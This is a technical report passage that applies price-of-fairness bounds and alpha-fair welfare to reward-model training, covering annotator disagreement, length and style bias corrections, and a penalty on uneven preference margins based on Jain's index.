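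With a single link, every connection would use the same capacity per unit of speed. Any division that used the whole link would therefore have the same total speed, and fairness would not reduce it. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a more general result, by Chakrabarty and others, for utility sets that are polymatroids. A polymatroid is defined by a limit on the total utility of every subgroup, and each additional member raises the limit by less as the subgroup grows. Every allocation on its Pareto frontier has the same total utility. However, the condition is restrictive, and Bertsimas and colleagues know of no broad class of practical problems that meets it.

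The price of fairness in real problems can be well below the worst case. In their 2012 paper, they used flight data from two days of bad weather to calculate how US regulators could have divided take-off and landing slots among four airlines. Each airline's utility was the delay it avoided compared with the current first-come, first-served rule. On 13 May 2005, the schedule with the least total delay would have saved 4,230 minutes, but one airline would have saved nothing and another more than half the total. Max-min fairness would have saved 3,870 minutes, split equally. Its price was 8.5%, compared with a bound of 36% for four parties.

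For the same flights and storms, the price of fairness was much higher when utility was based on passengers' delays instead of flights' delays. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so a minute saved on one of their flights added more to total utility. Max-min fairness then reduced total utility by 31% on that day and 27% on the other, compared with an upper bound of 53% for parties whose maximum utilities differ by this factor.

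The price of fairness can vanish as the number of parties grows if no party is systematically harder to satisfy. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, proved this for max-min fairness in the division of indivisible goods. Their proof assumes that each party's utility for each good is an independent random draw from one distribution, and that extremely high utilities are rare enough. For example, if 100 parties get one good each and utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives the worst-off party an expected utility of about 0.95, which leaves little to gain by neglecting anyone. The result depends heavily on independence, so it no longer applies if everyone wants the same few goods or some parties get little from any good.

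### The price of efficiency

A decision-maker who wants a higher total may have to accept a worse outcome for the worst-off party. Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of efficiency as the fraction by which that party's utility falls short of what max-min fairness would guarantee. With equal maximum utilities and a compact, convex utility set,

price of efficiency ≤ 1 − min over x in [ξ, 1] of ((n − 1)x + x^(1−α)) / (n − 1 + x^(1−α))

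where ξ is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies (1 − ξ)/ξ^α = n − 1. This bound is tight. The worst case has one party that is expensive to serve and n − 1 that are cheap, and x is the expensive party's utility as a fraction of the others'. At α = 1 the formula simplifies to (1 − 1/n)², which is 25% for two parties and 98% for 100. Proportional fairness can thus leave one party in a large group with about a fiftieth of what max-min fairness would have given it.

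For four parties, the two bounds compare as follows:

| α | Largest loss of total utility | Largest loss for the worst-off party |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| α → ∞ | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest using such figures to choose α. With four parties, a manager who will not risk losing more than 20% of the total could set α at about 0.6. One who wants to balance the two losses would choose a value near 2. They also argue that there is little reason to choose a finite value above 2 with four parties, because full max-min fairness raises the largest possible loss of the total by only about six percentage points.

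The balance is less exact than it looks in the table. Total utility falls most when about half the parties take a lot of resources to serve, while the worst-off party loses most when only one does, so a single problem may not have both losses. In the flight-delay calculation for 13 May 2005, α = 2 reduced the total by 7.6% and left the worst-off airline less than 4% below its max-min level. At α = 1 the losses were 6.6% and 7.7%, so a manager who had seen the data might have preferred α = 1. The argument for relying on worst cases is partly political. Airlines could dispute which historical days to use, but the bounds do not depend on that choice.

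### When the parties' maximum utilities differ

The results depend strongly on the common assumption that all parties have equal maximum utilities. In the earlier example, two parties have maximum utilities of 10 and 4 and a straight-line trade-off. Proportional fairness gives them 5 and 2, a total of 7 instead of 10, so the price of fairness is 30%. The limit for two parties with equal maxima is 8.6%. If both maxima were 10, every allocation on the line would have the same total and the price would be zero.

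Bertsimas and colleagues gave weaker bounds for this case in their 2011 paper. For max-min fairness,

price ≤ 1 − [4n/(n + 1)²] × (average maximum utility / largest maximum utility)

Their version of max-min fairness first divides each party's utility by its maximum, as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution does. In the example the bound is 38%, while the actual price is 30%. For proportional fairness, if m is the smallest maximum utility, M the largest and S the sum of them all,

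price ≤ 1 − [(2√n − 1)/n] × (m/M) − 1/n + m/S

This gives 42% for the same two parties. The 2012 paper contains a formula for every α that depends only on the ratio of the largest maximum to the smallest, M/m:

price ≤ 1 − min over x in [1, n] of ((M/m)^(1/α) x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / ((M/m)^(1/α) x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)(M/m)x)

At α = 1 and a ratio of 2.5 it gives 30%, which the straight-line example reaches exactly.

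Cao and colleagues derived bounds that are tight for any combination of maximum utilities, both for proportional fairness and for the rescaled form of max-min fairness. The price of fairness is highest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. In this worst case, the share of total utility that remains shrinks in proportion to 1/n as n grows. Under the 2011 bounds, it could shrink faster, roughly as 1/n^1.25 for proportional fairness and 1/n² for max-min fairness.

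The inequality w_j ≤ 1 in the knapsack proof implies that proportional fairness gives every party at least 1/n of its own maximum. The fair total is therefore at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima, and no allocation can have a total above that sum. This is why the price can't exceed 1 − 1/n, or 50% for two parties, however unequal the parties are.

Max-min fairness without rescaling offers no such protection. If one party could get at most 1,000 and the other at most 1, again with a straight-line trade-off, equalizing their utilities gives each just under 1 and loses 99.8% of the largest possible total. Proportional fairness would give them 500 and 0.5.

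### What happens without convexity

Without convexity, the price of fairness can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even for two parties with equal maximum utilities. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a problem that has three possible outcomes. The decision-maker can give everything to the first party, for utilities of 1 and 0; give everything to the second, for utilities of 0 and 1; or split the resources, which gives each party a small utility ε. Max-min fairness requires the split because it is the only outcome in which nobody gets zero. The total utility falls from 1 to 2ε, so the price of fairness is 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the parties lose 98% of the total.

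Maximizing the product of the utilities also selects the split. None of the three outcomes meets the original definition of proportional fairness, since moving from the split to either extreme raises one party's utility by 9,900% and lowers the other's by 100%. The paper's practical example is wireless networks with severe interference, where two transmitters that broadcast at once can drown each other out, though either would work well alone.

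If the transmitters alternate, or the decision-maker flips a coin, each party has an average utility of 0.5 and the price of fairness is zero. This works only if the parties care about their average over many rounds or accept an equal chance as a fair outcome, because a party that loses a single coin flip still gets nothing.

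## When fairness must cost a reward model accuracy

Bertsimas and colleagues developed their bounds for problems such as dividing landing slots or network capacity, and reward models only partly meet the premises of those bounds. The check of the premises below and the worked examples are this report's own analysis, not published results.

Fairness can lower total utility only if the parties' interests conflict. If one reward model can give every party its maximum utility at the same time, every alpha-fair rule picks that model and the price of fairness is zero. Helpfulness and harmlessness data come fairly close to this case, because they contain different prompts and a large enough network can learn to rank both kinds well. Ouyang and colleagues treat rewards as an infinite resource and leave the limit on the total out of their formulation. Conflicts arise when a small network can improve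 on one kind of data only by getting worse on another, and they are unavoidable when two people judge the same pair differently.

Requiring equal accuracy across groups can lower average accuracy even when the groups' preferences don't conflict. Suppose the best possible model predicts 95% of one group's choices and 73% of another's, because the second group chooses less consistently. If the groups are the same size, average accuracy is 84%. The only way to equalize accuracy is to make the model worse for the first group. This is known as levelling down, and it lowers the average to 73% without helping either group.

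The constraint that Choi and colleagues call demographic parity also compares groups directly, but it uses the average probability that the model gives to the human choice. In this example, those averages would be 0.905 and 0.606 for a well-calibrated model. Training could close the gap by lowering the model's confidence to 62% on every pair from the first group. This would change no rankings, so accuracy would stay at 84% and only the preference fit would get worse.

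### Who the parties are and what counts as their utility

The bounds depend on the number of parties, which is partly a choice for a reward model because the parties could be annotators, demographic groups or kinds of data. Ouyang and colleagues' formula has a separate entry for each preference pair, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs would have 100,000 parties. The bound on the price of proportional fairness would then be 99.4%, which is too loose to help a developer.

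Preference accuracy can serve as the utility measure because it always lies between 0 and 1, but log-likelihood can't, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Adding log 2, or about 0.69, turns the average log-likelihood into the gain over a coin flip. That gain is positive for every party whose choices the model predicts better than chance, so the bounds could apply to models that do no worse than chance for any party.

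The simplest bounds also require equal maximum utilities, and accuracy comes closer to meeting this requirement than the gain in log-likelihood does. For one annotator from each of the groups above, if each annotator's consistency doesn't vary between pairs, the maximum accuracies are 95% and 73%, a ratio of 1.3. The maximum gains in log-likelihood over a coin flip are 0.49 and 0.11, a ratio of 4.5. The 2012 formula for unequal maxima then limits the price of proportional fairness to 14% for accuracy and 39% for the gain in log-likelihood, compared with 8.6% if the maxima were equal.

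### One network or a mixture

Convexity is the hardest premise to satisfy, but choosing randomly between networks makes the utility set convex. Suppose that network A is 100% accurate for one annotator and 60% for another, and that network B has the reverse accuracies. A developer who flips a coin for each pair to choose a network, then scores both answers with it, gives both annotators an expected accuracy of 80%. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* similarly describes a method that finds a randomized classifier with the lowest training error the fairness constraints allow.

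Averaging the two networks' scores does not have the same effect. If A gives the contested pairs a margin of 2 in one direction and B gives them a margin of 1 in the other, the average margin is 0.5 in A's direction. The combined model then prefers the same response as A's annotator on every contested pair, so the accuracies are still 100% and 60%.

Log-likelihood behaves better than accuracy when scores are averaged, because log σ(m) is a concave function of the margin m. On the same contested pairs, the first annotator's log-likelihood is −0.13 under A and −1.31 under B, which averages to −0.72, while the averaged scores give −0.47. For the second annotator, the average is −1.22 and the averaged scores give −0.97. Both annotators do at least as well with averaged scores as under the coin flip, as the convexity premise requires. However, log-likelihood fails the condition on signs, which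 accuracy meets even though it may fail convexity.

Random mixtures are less useful for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N sampling. Training maximizes the expected reward, and when a coin flip chooses between two models, the expected reward is the average of their scores. A policy trained on the mixture would therefore learn to please A's annotator on the contested pairs, just as it would with averaged scores.

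Choi and colleagues' algorithm returns a single network instead of a mixture. As written, it trains a series of networks from fresh random starting points and then averages their parameters. The fairness guarantee applies to this averaged network. However, two networks can produce the same scores from very different parameters, and averaging them may give a network that does poorly on both accuracy and fairness, so the guarantee seems safer for the mixture than for the average.

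A single network can still approximate a convex utility set if it can distinguish the contested pairs from one another. It could match one annotator's preferences on half of those pairs and the other's on the rest, without any randomness.

### Ten annotators who disagree

Suppose that ten annotators judge the same pairs. They all agree on 60% of them. On the other 40%, seven annotators prefer one answer and three prefer the other. If the model sides with the majority on a share s of the contested pairs, the accuracies are

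majority: 0.6 + 0.4s

minority: 0.6 + 0.4(1 − s)

At s = 1, the model is 100% accurate for seven of the ten parties and 60% accurate for the other three, so its mean accuracy is 88%. This is the utilitarian choice, and no model can be more accurate on the pooled data. Max-min fairness sets s to 0.5, which gives everyone 80% accuracy. The relative loss in mean accuracy is (88 − 80)/88, or 9.1%. The general bound on this loss for ten parties is 67%.

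Intermediate values of α have less effect than one might expect. At the utilitarian outcome, moving a little accuracy from the majority to the minority costs seven people and benefits three. An alpha-fair rule accepts this only if the worse-off annotators' lower accuracy outweighs their smaller number:

3 × 0.6^(−α) > 7 × 1^(−α)

This holds when α exceeds log(7/3)/log(5/3), which is about 1.66. Below that value, the alpha-fair model is the same as the utilitarian one, so proportional fairness (α = 1) has no effect.

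The result depends heavily on whether utility includes the uncontested pairs. The model gets those right for everybody, so with them included, the minority starts at 60% accuracy and does not look especially badly off. If utility is accuracy on the contested pairs alone, the minority starts at zero, and every α above 0 gives it some accuracy on those pairs. The table shows both versions, with accuracies and accuracy losses calculated over all pairs.

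| α | Majority and minority accuracy, utility from all pairs | Price | Majority and minority accuracy, utility from contested pairs | Price | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 60% | 0% | 100% and 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% and 60% | 0% | 88% and 72% | 5.5% | 47% |
| 2 | 96.7% and 63.3% | 1.5% | 84.2% and 75.8% | 7.2% | 56% |
| 5 | 86.8% and 73.2% | 6.0% | 81.7% and 78.3% | 8.3% | 63% |
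| α → ∞ | 80% and 80% | 9.1% | 80% and 80% | 9.1% | 67% |

Counting points above chance gives an intermediate result, a 3.6% loss at α = 1. A developer's finding that proportional fairness caused no loss may therefore depend more on where the utility scale's zero point was set than on the annotators.

The bounds apply to the relative loss in whatever utility the rule uses, so the figure to compare with the 47% bound is the loss on the contested pairs alone. Proportional fairness lowers mean accuracy on those pairs from 70% to 58%, a relative loss of 17%, which is still far below the bound.

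If each camp counts as one party, whatever its size, every division of the contested pairs gives the same total of 160 points. The price of fairness is therefore zero, but accuracy on the pooled data still falls from 88% to 80% if the developer chooses the equal division.

Accuracy also allows a tighter bound than the general one when there are many annotators. A model that flips a coin for each pair agrees with every annotator half the time, so max-min fairness can guarantee everyone at least 50% accuracy. Since no model can be more than 100% accurate, the price of max-min fairness can't exceed 50%, however many annotators there are, whereas the general bound for 100 parties is 96%. If a single annotator disagrees with a unanimous majority on every pair, the price approaches 50% as the majority grows.

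These figures assume that the model can split the contested pairs between the two camps in any proportion. If every contested pair compares a blunt answer with a tactful one, the model may learn to favor the same camp every time. That leaves only two possible outcomes, and the worst-off annotators get 60% in both. Switching from the majority's side to the minority's would leave seven people at 60% instead of three, so even a rule that puts the worst off first would keep the majority's model. Fairness doesn't reduce accuracy here, but only because the set of outcomes isn't convex and contains no compromise between the camps.

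The conflict disappears if the reward model also receives the annotator's identity, because it can then score the same answer differently for different people. How accurately it predicts each annotator's preferences would depend on how much data the developer has about that person.

### Evening out prompts costs nothing

Differences in average reward between kinds of prompt are a much easier problem, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. A developer can shift all the scores for a prompt x by any amount c(x) that depends only on x. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* proves that this changes no predicted probability, so preference accuracy and preference fit both stay the same.

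Ouyang and colleagues found a gap between helpfulness and harmlessness scores on HH-RLHF. The midpoint between the average preferred and rejected scores is −1.83 for helpfulness and −4.69 for harmlessness. Adding 2.87 to every score on a harmlessness prompt would bring the two midpoints together. The average preferred harmlessness answer would rise from −4.15 to −1.28, well above the average rejected helpfulness answer at −2.26. Accuracy and the average margins of 0.87 and 1.08 wouldn't change, because both answers to a prompt would shift by the same amount.

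A developer can make this correction after training by subtracting the average score for each kind of prompt. Using a penalty during training is less certain to preserve accuracy, because the same parameters determine both the level of the scores and the margins. Ouyang and colleagues' penalty also depends only on the margins, not on any gap between the average scores for the two kinds of data, so it can narrow that gap only indirectly.

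After the correction, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all answers for further training would select more harmlessness answers. But best-of-N sampling would select the same answers, and in theory reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would lead to the same policy.

Some reinforcement learning code divides rewards by their spread across a whole batch. A wide reward gap between kinds of prompt increases that spread and shrinks every margin. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by a number is equivalent to dividing β by it. Removing the gap could therefore let the policy move further from the original model, even though the reward model's accuracy is unchanged.

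### Evening out features of the answer usually costs something

Unlike a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt, a correction for length can change the ranking, because two answers to one prompt can have different lengths. Adding a term c(y) that depends on the answer changes the margin by c(y_1) − c(y_2). Suppose a 300-word answer scores 0.8 higher than a 100-word one. Deducting 0.5 points per 100 words lowers the longer answer's score by 1.5 and the shorter one's by 0.5, so the margin becomes −0.2 and the ranking reverses. If people preferred the longer answer for its content, the model now ranks the pair incorrectly. The same is true of corrections for dialect or formatting when these differ between the answers.

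How much accuracy the model loses depends partly on how strongly the feature predicts people's choices. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people prefer the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. If the share is 60% and a developer requires the model to favour the longer answer in exactly half of the pairs, the model must disagree with at least 10% of the labels, so its accuracy can be at most 90%. This maximum falls from 94% when the share is 56% to 87% when it is 63%.

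The loss can be much smaller if people are divided on the pairs whose ranking changes. If a share p of people prefer one answer, ranking it below the other lowers expected accuracy on that pair by 2p − 1. That is 90 percentage points when 95% of people prefer the answer and 10 points when 55% do. If the developer could meet the length requirement by reversing only pairs with a 55% majority, reversing 10% of all rankings would reduce overall accuracy by one point.

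Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, studied this trade-off for classifiers in general. They asked how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness, and what the most accurate fair classifier looks like. For the fairness measures they consider, that classifier predicts "yes" when the estimated probability exceeds a threshold that varies from case to case. Their results carry over fairly naturally to reward models, since Choi and colleagues treat ranking a pair as binary classification.

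Moving a threshold in a reward model means adding a bonus to the scores of some answers. Suppose a developer wants an answer in one dialect to win whenever the model gives it at least a 40% chance of being preferred to an answer in another. The developer can do this by adding log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the scores of answers in the first dialect. This reverses the ranking only in pairs where that chance was between 40% and 50%. If those pairs make up 5% of the data and are spread evenly across that range, accuracy falls by half a percentage point. A larger bonus also reverses rankings on which people agree more strongly, so each further step towards equality tends to reduce accuracy more than the last.

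Menon and Williamson also relate the size of the trade-off to how closely the sensitive feature aligns with the target. If dialect is unrelated to which answer people prefer, an accurate model already favours each dialect equally often, so requiring it to do so doesn't reduce accuracy. If everyone always prefers the same dialect, the requirement lowers accuracy to 50%.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on what the developer means by neutrality. *One Bias After Another (2026)* aims to remove the effect of length only between answers that are equally correct, so a longer answer can still score higher when it is better. Treating all long and short answers equally would require the model to ignore such differences in quality. On grade-school mathematics problems with answers that varied in wordiness, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent models penalized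 them too much. Removing the relevant signal from the models' internal representations closed these gaps without reducing baseline accuracy.

### When the recorded labels are biased

So far, the recorded choices have counted as correct. But annotators sometimes pick an answer because it looks thorough, when on reflection they would prefer the other. Suppose this happened in 10 of 100 pairs, and the other 90 labels reflect what people really want. A model that reproduces all the labels is 100% accurate on the recorded preferences but 90% accurate on the intended ones. If a model corrects all ten mistakes, its accuracy is 100% on the intended preferences and 90% on the recorded ones. A developer who tests only against the recorded labels would see a ten-point loss and might reject the better model.

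The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to this situation. They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on about 75,000 preference pairs, then estimated how each pair affected the model's reliance on style. They reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. For about 5% of pairs the calculated weight was negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which trained the second model to prefer the answer that the original label had rejected.

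Both models were tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted.

| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
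| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The original model did worse than chance on the hard pairs, and the correction fixed much of that but lowered accuracy on the easy ones. Whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. With 60% easy and 40% hard pairs, it would fall from 69.5% to 66.8%. With the proportions reversed, it would rise from 60.5% to 63.4%. If style and quality usually go together in a developer's held-out data, removing a style bias will tend to lower measured accuracy.

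Some of the loss was real, however. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy pairs where a model should answer a harmless request instead of refusing it. Refusals are usually short, so a correction against long answers also favours unnecessary refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Setting separate targets for different kinds of task reduced the loss on easy pairs to 5.6 points and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. However, this version lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, while the simpler one lost 1.4.

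Correcting a bias can also raise measured accuracy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration (2024)* estimates the effect of length on a trained model's rewards from the average reward of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. The gain is evidence against the idea that fairness always reduces accuracy, though we can infer little from it about agreement with the labels on which those models were trained.

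The argument from biased labels needs independent evidence about what people want. Otherwise a developer could explain away any drop in accuracy by calling the lost preferences a bias. Length illustrates the difficulty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* presents a method for removing length bias but notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. Collecting a second round of more careful judgements on the disputed pairs could help to show whether the lost preferences were biases or what people wanted.

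Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed test distribution, including ranking accuracy, can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the test. In their experiment, a length penalty during reinforcement learning made a small language model's answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. They recommend testing a corrected reward model on the answers that policies write when they optimize against it, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length.

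## How a penalty on uneven reward margins works

Ouyang and colleagues took their penalty from the theory of sharing network capacity. They treat the margins of preference pairs as amounts of a resource, measure how evenly the reward model distributes it across the pairs, and add that measure to the training objective.

### Measuring how even the margins are

The allocation is a list of margins m_1, …, m_n, with one entry for each preference pair. If s_i is the share of the total margin that goes to pair i, so that s_i = m_i / (m_1 + … + m_n), the fairness measure is

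F_τ = sign(1 − τ) × [Σ s_i^(1−τ)]^(1/τ)

The sign is +1 when τ is below 1 and −1 when τ is above 1. As long as all margins are positive, a higher F always means a more even allocation. When all n margins are equal, F is n for τ below 1 and −n for τ above 1.

The formula comes from *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation* (Lan, Kao and colleagues, 2010), which derives a family of fairness measures, including several older ones, from five axioms. Ouyang and colleagues rely on three properties of this family: small changes in the margins change F only slightly, multiplying all margins by the same positive number doesn't change F, and when there are only two pairs, F rises as their margins get closer.

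At τ = −1 the formula becomes

F = (Σ m_i)² / Σ m_i² = n × J

where J is Jain's index, a common measure of fairness in computer networks. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, illustrate it with 20 dollars for 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people get two dollars each and the others get nothing, it is 0.1.

The choice of measure affects how unfair an allocation looks. Lan (2019), in *Fairness*, compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). The ratio of the smallest share to the largest is 0.33 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so by that measure the first is 33 times as fair. Jain's index gives 0.86 and 0.41, so by that measure the first is only about twice as fair.

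Jain and colleagues rejected the variance as a measure of unfairness because it depends on the unit: measuring an allocation in cents instead of dollars multiplies its variance by 10,000. In a reward model, training could also reduce the variance by shrinking every margin towards zero, which would push every predicted preference towards 50%. F ignores scale, so two margins of 0.02 score the same as two margins of 2, and the ordinary loss is lower for the larger margins.

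The axioms are open to debate. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) describes one as a technical condition that Lan and colleagues adopted to make their family unique. It also quotes Chen and Hooker on the partition axiom, which concerns how a whole system's fairness follows from the fairness of its parts. They find it unclear how anyone could judge whether such an abstract requirement suits a particular application.

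### What the penalty adds to the ordinary loss

In the additive version of the method, training minimizes

loss = −average of log σ(m_i) − λ F_τ

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and λ is the penalty weight, which Ouyang and colleagues typically set to 0.1. For DPO they use the same formula with implicit margins. The factor β cancels out of F because it multiplies every margin equally, but it still affects the first term.

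Suppose a model could give two preference pairs margins of 3 and 1, or of 2 and 2.

| | Margins 3 and 1 | Margins 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| F at τ = −1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Loss with the penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.021 | −0.073 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is already lower for the even pair, and it accounts for more than half of the difference in the last row. The loss is lower because −log σ(m) flattens out as m grows. At margins of 3 and 1, a small increase in the lower margin reduces the loss 5.7 times as much as the same increase in the higher one. An alpha-fair rule with α = 1.6 would give the same ratio. No single α matches the loss at all margins, though, because the loss depends on more than the ratio of the margins. At margins of 6 and 2, which have the same ratio as 3 and 1, the matching α would be 3.5.

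The ordinary reward model loss therefore already favors even margins, and the penalty strengthens this effect. The penalty can change which set of margins has the lower loss when the more even set has a smaller total. Margins of 1.5 and 1.5 have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.201, compared with 0.181 for margins of 3 and 1. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, the even pair has the lower loss, 0.001 compared with 0.021.

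### The effect on confidence

A reward model with equal margins is equally confident about every pair, which is wrong when people agree more about some pairs than others. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same answer in one pair and 60% do in another. The margins that best fit their choices are 2.94 and 0.41. If the two margins must be equal, the best value for both is 1.24, which gives the popular answer a probability of 77.5% in each pair. The average log-likelihood per pair then falls by about 0.10 nats (natural-log units), from −0.436 to −0.533, while accuracy stays at 77.5%.

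This example overstates the damage when the training data include the minority's choices. Each time an annotator picks the less popular answer, a model that ranks the popular answer higher has a negative margin on that choice. If a share p of annotators prefer the popular answer and the model scores it m points higher, the average margin for that pair is (2p − 1)m. For a large batch, Jain's index is highest when each m is proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. The best-fitting margins in that proportion are 2.74 and 0.61, and they raise the loss by only about 0.003 nats per pair compared with the unconstrained fit.

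A short calculation explains why the index has this effect. Suppose we multiply all the margins by one number c, chosen to bring them as close to 1 as possible. The mean squared distance that remains is

min over c of (1/n) Σ (1 − c m_i)² = 1 − J

For margins of 3 and 1, the best c is 0.4. The rescaled margins are 1.2 and 0.4, and their mean squared distance from 1 is 0.2, so J is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Raising Jain's index therefore amounts to fitting the human choices by least squares, up to the scale of the scores. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a least-squares fit ranks each pair as most people do. Even a heavy penalty at τ = −1 then does not reduce accuracy, provided the Bradley-Terry term keeps the scores from ranking the pairs backwards.

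A real network can't fit every pair, so the two terms can lead to different compromises. Least squares penalizes a correct margin for being too large, while the Bradley-Terry loss always falls as a correct margin grows. According to Jain and colleagues, increasing one party's allocation raises the index only if that party has less than Σ m² / Σ m, which is 2.5 for margins of 3 and 1. A network that uses some of its capacity to lower margins above this threshold might rank other pairs better or worse, and only experiments can show which.

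### How the measure relates to alpha-fairness

The measure F describes only how evenly a total is divided. Alpha-fair welfare also depends on the size of the total, but for positive margins it splits neatly into the two. If T is the total margin, then m_i = T s_i, and for α other than 0 and 1

W_α = Σ m_i^(1−α) / (1−α) = T^(1−α) × |F_α|^α / (1−α)

where F_α is the fairness measure with τ = α. When α is between 0 and 1, taking logarithms and dividing by 1 − α doesn't change which allocation comes out on top, so W_α ranks allocations in the same order as

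log T + λ log |F_α|, with λ = α / (1 − α)

At α = 0.5, for example, λ is 1, and the rule maximizes the total multiplied by the fairness measure.

The same expression holds for α above 1, but F and the coefficient α / (1 − α) both become negative (at α = 2, the coefficient is −2). More even margins shrink |F|, and because the coefficient is negative, a smaller |F| still raises the score. At α = 1, the measure gives every allocation the same value, and proportional fairness appears only in the limit as α approaches 1.

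*Multi-Resource Allocation* (Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues, 2012) uses this factorization to study the effect of giving evenness more weight than alpha-fairness does. The paper puts its exponent on the total instead of on the measure, so that exponent is the reciprocal of the weight here. For τ above 0, the paper shows that the rule always prefers an allocation in which some party gains and nobody loses if and only if the absolute value of the weight is at most τ / |1 − τ|. With any larger weight, the rule can favour levelling down.

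Ten preference pairs are enough to show this at τ = 0.5, where the limit is 1. Nine have a margin of 0.1, and the tenth has a margin of either 3.6 or 0.9.

| Margin of the tenth pair | Total T | F | T × F (weight 1) | T × F² (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 | 22.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8 | 14.4 | 115.2 |

With a weight of 1, which corresponds to α = 0.5, the rule gives the larger margin a better score. With a weight of 2, it gives a better score when the tenth margin is cut by three quarters, even though none of the other nine increases.

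The loss that Ouyang and colleagues use adds F itself to an average of log σ(m), not log F to the logarithm of the total, so their λ of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular α, even when τ does. Their loss can also favour levelling down. Lowering the margins from (3, 1) to (1, 1) raises the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.132 and raises F at τ = −1 by 0.4, so the penalized loss falls if λ exceeds 0.33. Because training changes margins in small steps, it starts to lower the higher margin at a smaller λ, about 0.15. If the margins are 5 and 1, a λ of 0.05 is enough. Training would also tend to raise the lower margin, so levelling down is most likely when the model can't learn to rank the low-margin pairs more confidently.

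### Why Jain's index matches no inequality-averse alpha

Ouyang and colleagues tested five values of τ with DPO and used τ = −1 when they varied the weight. The five measures for two pairs with margins of 3 and 1 are as follows.

| τ | F for margins 3 and 1 | F for margins 2 and 2 | Difference | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.59 | none that is averse to inequality |
| −1 | 1.60 | 2 | 0.40 | none that is averse to inequality |
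| 0.5 | 1.87 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2.31 | −2 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 10 | −3.48 | −2 | 1.48 | 10 |

Substituting α = −1 into the welfare formula gives half the sum of the squared margins, which rises when part of a smaller margin is transferred to a larger one. The coefficient α / (1 − α) becomes −1/2, so alpha-fair welfare at α = −1 rewards unevenness. Adding Jain's index with a positive weight rewards evenness, so it is a different rule.

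Changing α doesn't make an alpha-fair rule agree with Jain's index. Margins of (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) both have a total of 6 and a Jain's index of 0.67, because their squared distances from the average of 2 add up to 6 in each case. Every alpha-fair rule with α above 0 prefers (1, 1, 4), where no margin is zero. Jain's index penalizes a margin two points above the average as much as one two points below it, even though a low margin means that the reward model can barely tell the answers apart, while a high one may simply reflect that people agree.

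*How to measure efficiency?* (2007) raises a related objection from networking. Jain's index can fall when one user gains and nobody loses, so the allocation with the highest index may not be Pareto optimal. The max-min fair allocation may also have a lower index than another available allocation, so maximizing the index doesn't always do the most for the worst-off user.

A larger τ in the table doesn't always mean a stronger penalty. With the same λ, the gain from going from (3, 1) to (2, 2) is more than ten times as large at τ = 10 as at τ = 0.5, but it is larger at τ = −5 than at τ = 2. Comparing values of τ at a fixed λ therefore varies the strength of the penalty as well as the kind of fairness.

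### Wrongly ranked pairs and margins near zero

All these measures assume that no allocation is negative. Jain and colleagues state this condition and add that their coefficient isn't meaningful for distributions that allow negative values. But a reward model with 74% accuracy would have about 67 negative margins in a batch of 256, one for each pair it ranks wrongly.

If the model ranks two pairs wrongly by the same amount, with margins of −2 and −2, F at τ = −1 is 2, the highest possible value. Reversing the sign of every margin leaves all the shares unchanged, so F is the same for a reward model and for one that ranks every pair the opposite way. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 for margins of 2 and 2.127 for margins of −2, so it favors the correct ranking and determines the outcome when the weight on F is small enough.

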